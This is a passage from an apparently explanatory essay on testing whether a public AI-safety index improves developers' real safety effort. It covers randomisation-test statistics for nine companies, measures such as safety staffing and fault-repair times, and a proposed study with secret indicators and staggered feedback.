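The county also hired independent inspectors, who observed restaurants for 18 months without grading them. They found no significant improvement in how restaurants handled food. But the county's regular inspectors recorded far fewer of the serious violations that counted towards a grade, while recording minor violations at about the same rate as before. The regular inspectors had probably become more lenient. Anyone who judged the scheme by its scores would have concluded that restaurants were getting safer.

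### How much nine companies can show

A randomised study of AI developers would have very few participants. The randomisation test that Handan-Nader and colleagues used for their four regions shows how much such a small number matters.

Suppose a publisher picks three of five companies at random to name, then measures how much each of the five improves. Suppose the named companies improve by 30, 19 and 18 points and the others by 6 and 2. The test starts by assuming that naming made no difference to any company. Each company's improvement would then have been the same whether or not the publisher named it, and only the random choice determined which improvements ended up in which group.

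There are ten ways to choose three companies from five. The actual choice produced the largest gap between the groups of any of the ten, and a random draw would pick it one time in ten, so the one-sided p-value is 0.1. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. With only ten possible draws, the p-value could not have been lower than 0.1 even if the named companies had improved by 300 points each.

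The calculation is valid only if every assignment it counts was equally likely. Gender Shades also had three named companies and two unnamed ones, but the named companies were not chosen at random, so even a p-value of 0.1 would overstate the evidence.

A test with nine companies is much better than one with five. A publisher can choose four of the nine companies in 126 ways, so the most extreme result has a p-value of 1/126, or about 0.008. Even the sixth-largest of the 126 possible gaps gives a p-value below 0.05.

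A study of nine companies could miss a real effect. Suppose naming a company increases its improvement by one standard deviation of the ordinary differences between companies. If those differences are normally distributed, the study would find a statistically significant effect at the 0.05 level fewer than four times in ten. It would detect an effect twice as large about five times in six. A null result from one edition would therefore be weak evidence that the index had failed. Drawing lots again for the next edition and combining the results would make a real effect easier to detect, provided the effects of the first round had worn off.

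### Measuring effort outside the score

Even a well-designed study needs to measure the right thing. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) examined 167,574 restaurant inspections in Tennessee and found that average scores did not differ between restaurants that had outbreaks of food poisoning and those that did not. An index score may likewise have little to do with how hard a developer works on safety, so the publisher needs measures of effort that the score leaves out.

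| Measure | Where an outsider can get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Organisation charts, outside estimates, job advertisements | Companies define safety work differently |
| Share of computing power | Company statements, or an auditor with access to records | The same work may count as both safety and capability research |
| Days of testing before release | Press reports, outside testers' own dates | Better tools can make testing faster |
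| Time to fix a reported fault | The publisher's own record of warnings and retests | Some faults are harder to fix than others |
| Safeguards on unscored models | The publisher's own tests | Older models may no longer get updates |

Staff numbers are the most familiar measure, but few companies publish an organisation chart, so outsiders usually have to estimate them. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, or a few hundred people at most. The estimate is useful for judging the scale of the effort, but too imprecise to detect a 10% change at one company.

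Job advertisements are easier to follow from month to month. Epoch AI found that the share of Anthropic's open roles in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% in a year, and OpenAI's from 18% to 28%. A publisher could count safety roles in the same way. But as Epoch points out, an advertisement shows who a company wants to hire, not who works there. One listing might also lead to several hires or none.

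Another possible measure is the share of a company's published research that concerns safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares this share across companies. A commenter objected that leading laboratories rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. If so, a company could raise its apparent share of safety research by publishing less of its other work.

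A publisher depends largely on what the developer chooses to report about computing power. Press reports have revealed testing times for some releases, and a publisher could collect testing times more regularly by asking outside testers when they got access to each model. The Future of Life Institute's survey already has six questions about outside testing before release and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams, so a few questions about dates and staff numbers would fit easily.

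The last two measures in the table don't depend on companies disclosing anything. A publisher can report a fault, retest the model every week and record when the fault disappears. It should also count the faults that remain. A developer that fixes two easy faults in ten days and ignores eight others has an average repair time of ten days, but it has fixed only 20% of the faults. The share fixed within 90 days is therefore a better measure than the average time.

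Testing models that rankings leave out shows whether a developer has improved its safeguards generally or only on the ranked model. If a cheap model that no leaderboard covers also becomes harder to misuse, the developer has probably done more than prepare for a test. None of these measures is conclusive on its own, but a company would find it hard to improve on all of them without doing more safety work.

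### A study for the next edition of an index

An index that covers nine companies and comes out twice a year, like the Future of Life Institute's, could run a small randomised study at little extra cost. King County's trial cost the county almost nothing apart from the independent inspectors. The publisher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose 40 indicators and announce 30 of them. Give a dated copy of the full list to an outsider, along with the scoring rules, the measures of effort and the planned analysis.
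2. Measure all nine companies on everything.
3. Have the outsider draw lots. Four companies receive detailed private feedback at once, and the other five wait three months.
4. Measure all nine again just before the second group receives its feedback.
5. Give the second group time to respond, then publish all nine companies' grades on the same day.
6. Publish the results of the study and the secret indicators, whatever the results show.

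The publisher must be able to check the secret indicators using public documents or its own tests, because asking developers about them in a survey would reveal them. It must also replace the indicators after each edition.

A simple random draw could put the three highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in the same group. The publisher can rule out such draws beforehand, as King County ruled out lopsided divisions of its restaurants. This leaves 105 of the 126 possible draws, and a test that counts only those can still give a p-value as low as 0.01.

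The feedback should stay private until publication day. If the companies in the second group could read it, they might start work on the same weaknesses, and the study would understate the effect. Some of the feedback may reach them anyway, since staff talk to one another and move between companies.

The next table gives invented results for such a study. It shows the average change in each group over the three months.

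| Measure | Early feedback | Late feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on announced indicators | +12 points | +4 points | +8 points |
| Score on secret indicators | +3 points | +3 points | 0 |
| Safety staff | +5% | +5% | 0 |
| Faults fixed within 90 days | 40% | 41% | −1 point |

Here the feedback seems to have improved only what companies knew the publisher would score. Without the late group for comparison, the publisher might have credited the index with all 12 points and the new staff. It would be much better evidence of greater safety effort if the secret indicators, staff and repairs increased only among the early companies.

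A company can publish a policy or add a filter within three months, but often can't retrain a model that quickly. The publisher should therefore keep measuring both groups after publication, even though the comparison becomes less clear once both have received feedback.

The study would also measure the effect of feedback from a publisher that is about to issue grades, rather than the effect of publishing them. To test the effect of publication, the publisher could randomly choose four companies and release their grades six months before the others'. During those months, customers would have grades for only four of the nine developers they were choosing between. A publisher might reasonably delay a minor indicator that long, but not evidence that a model on sale is dangerous.
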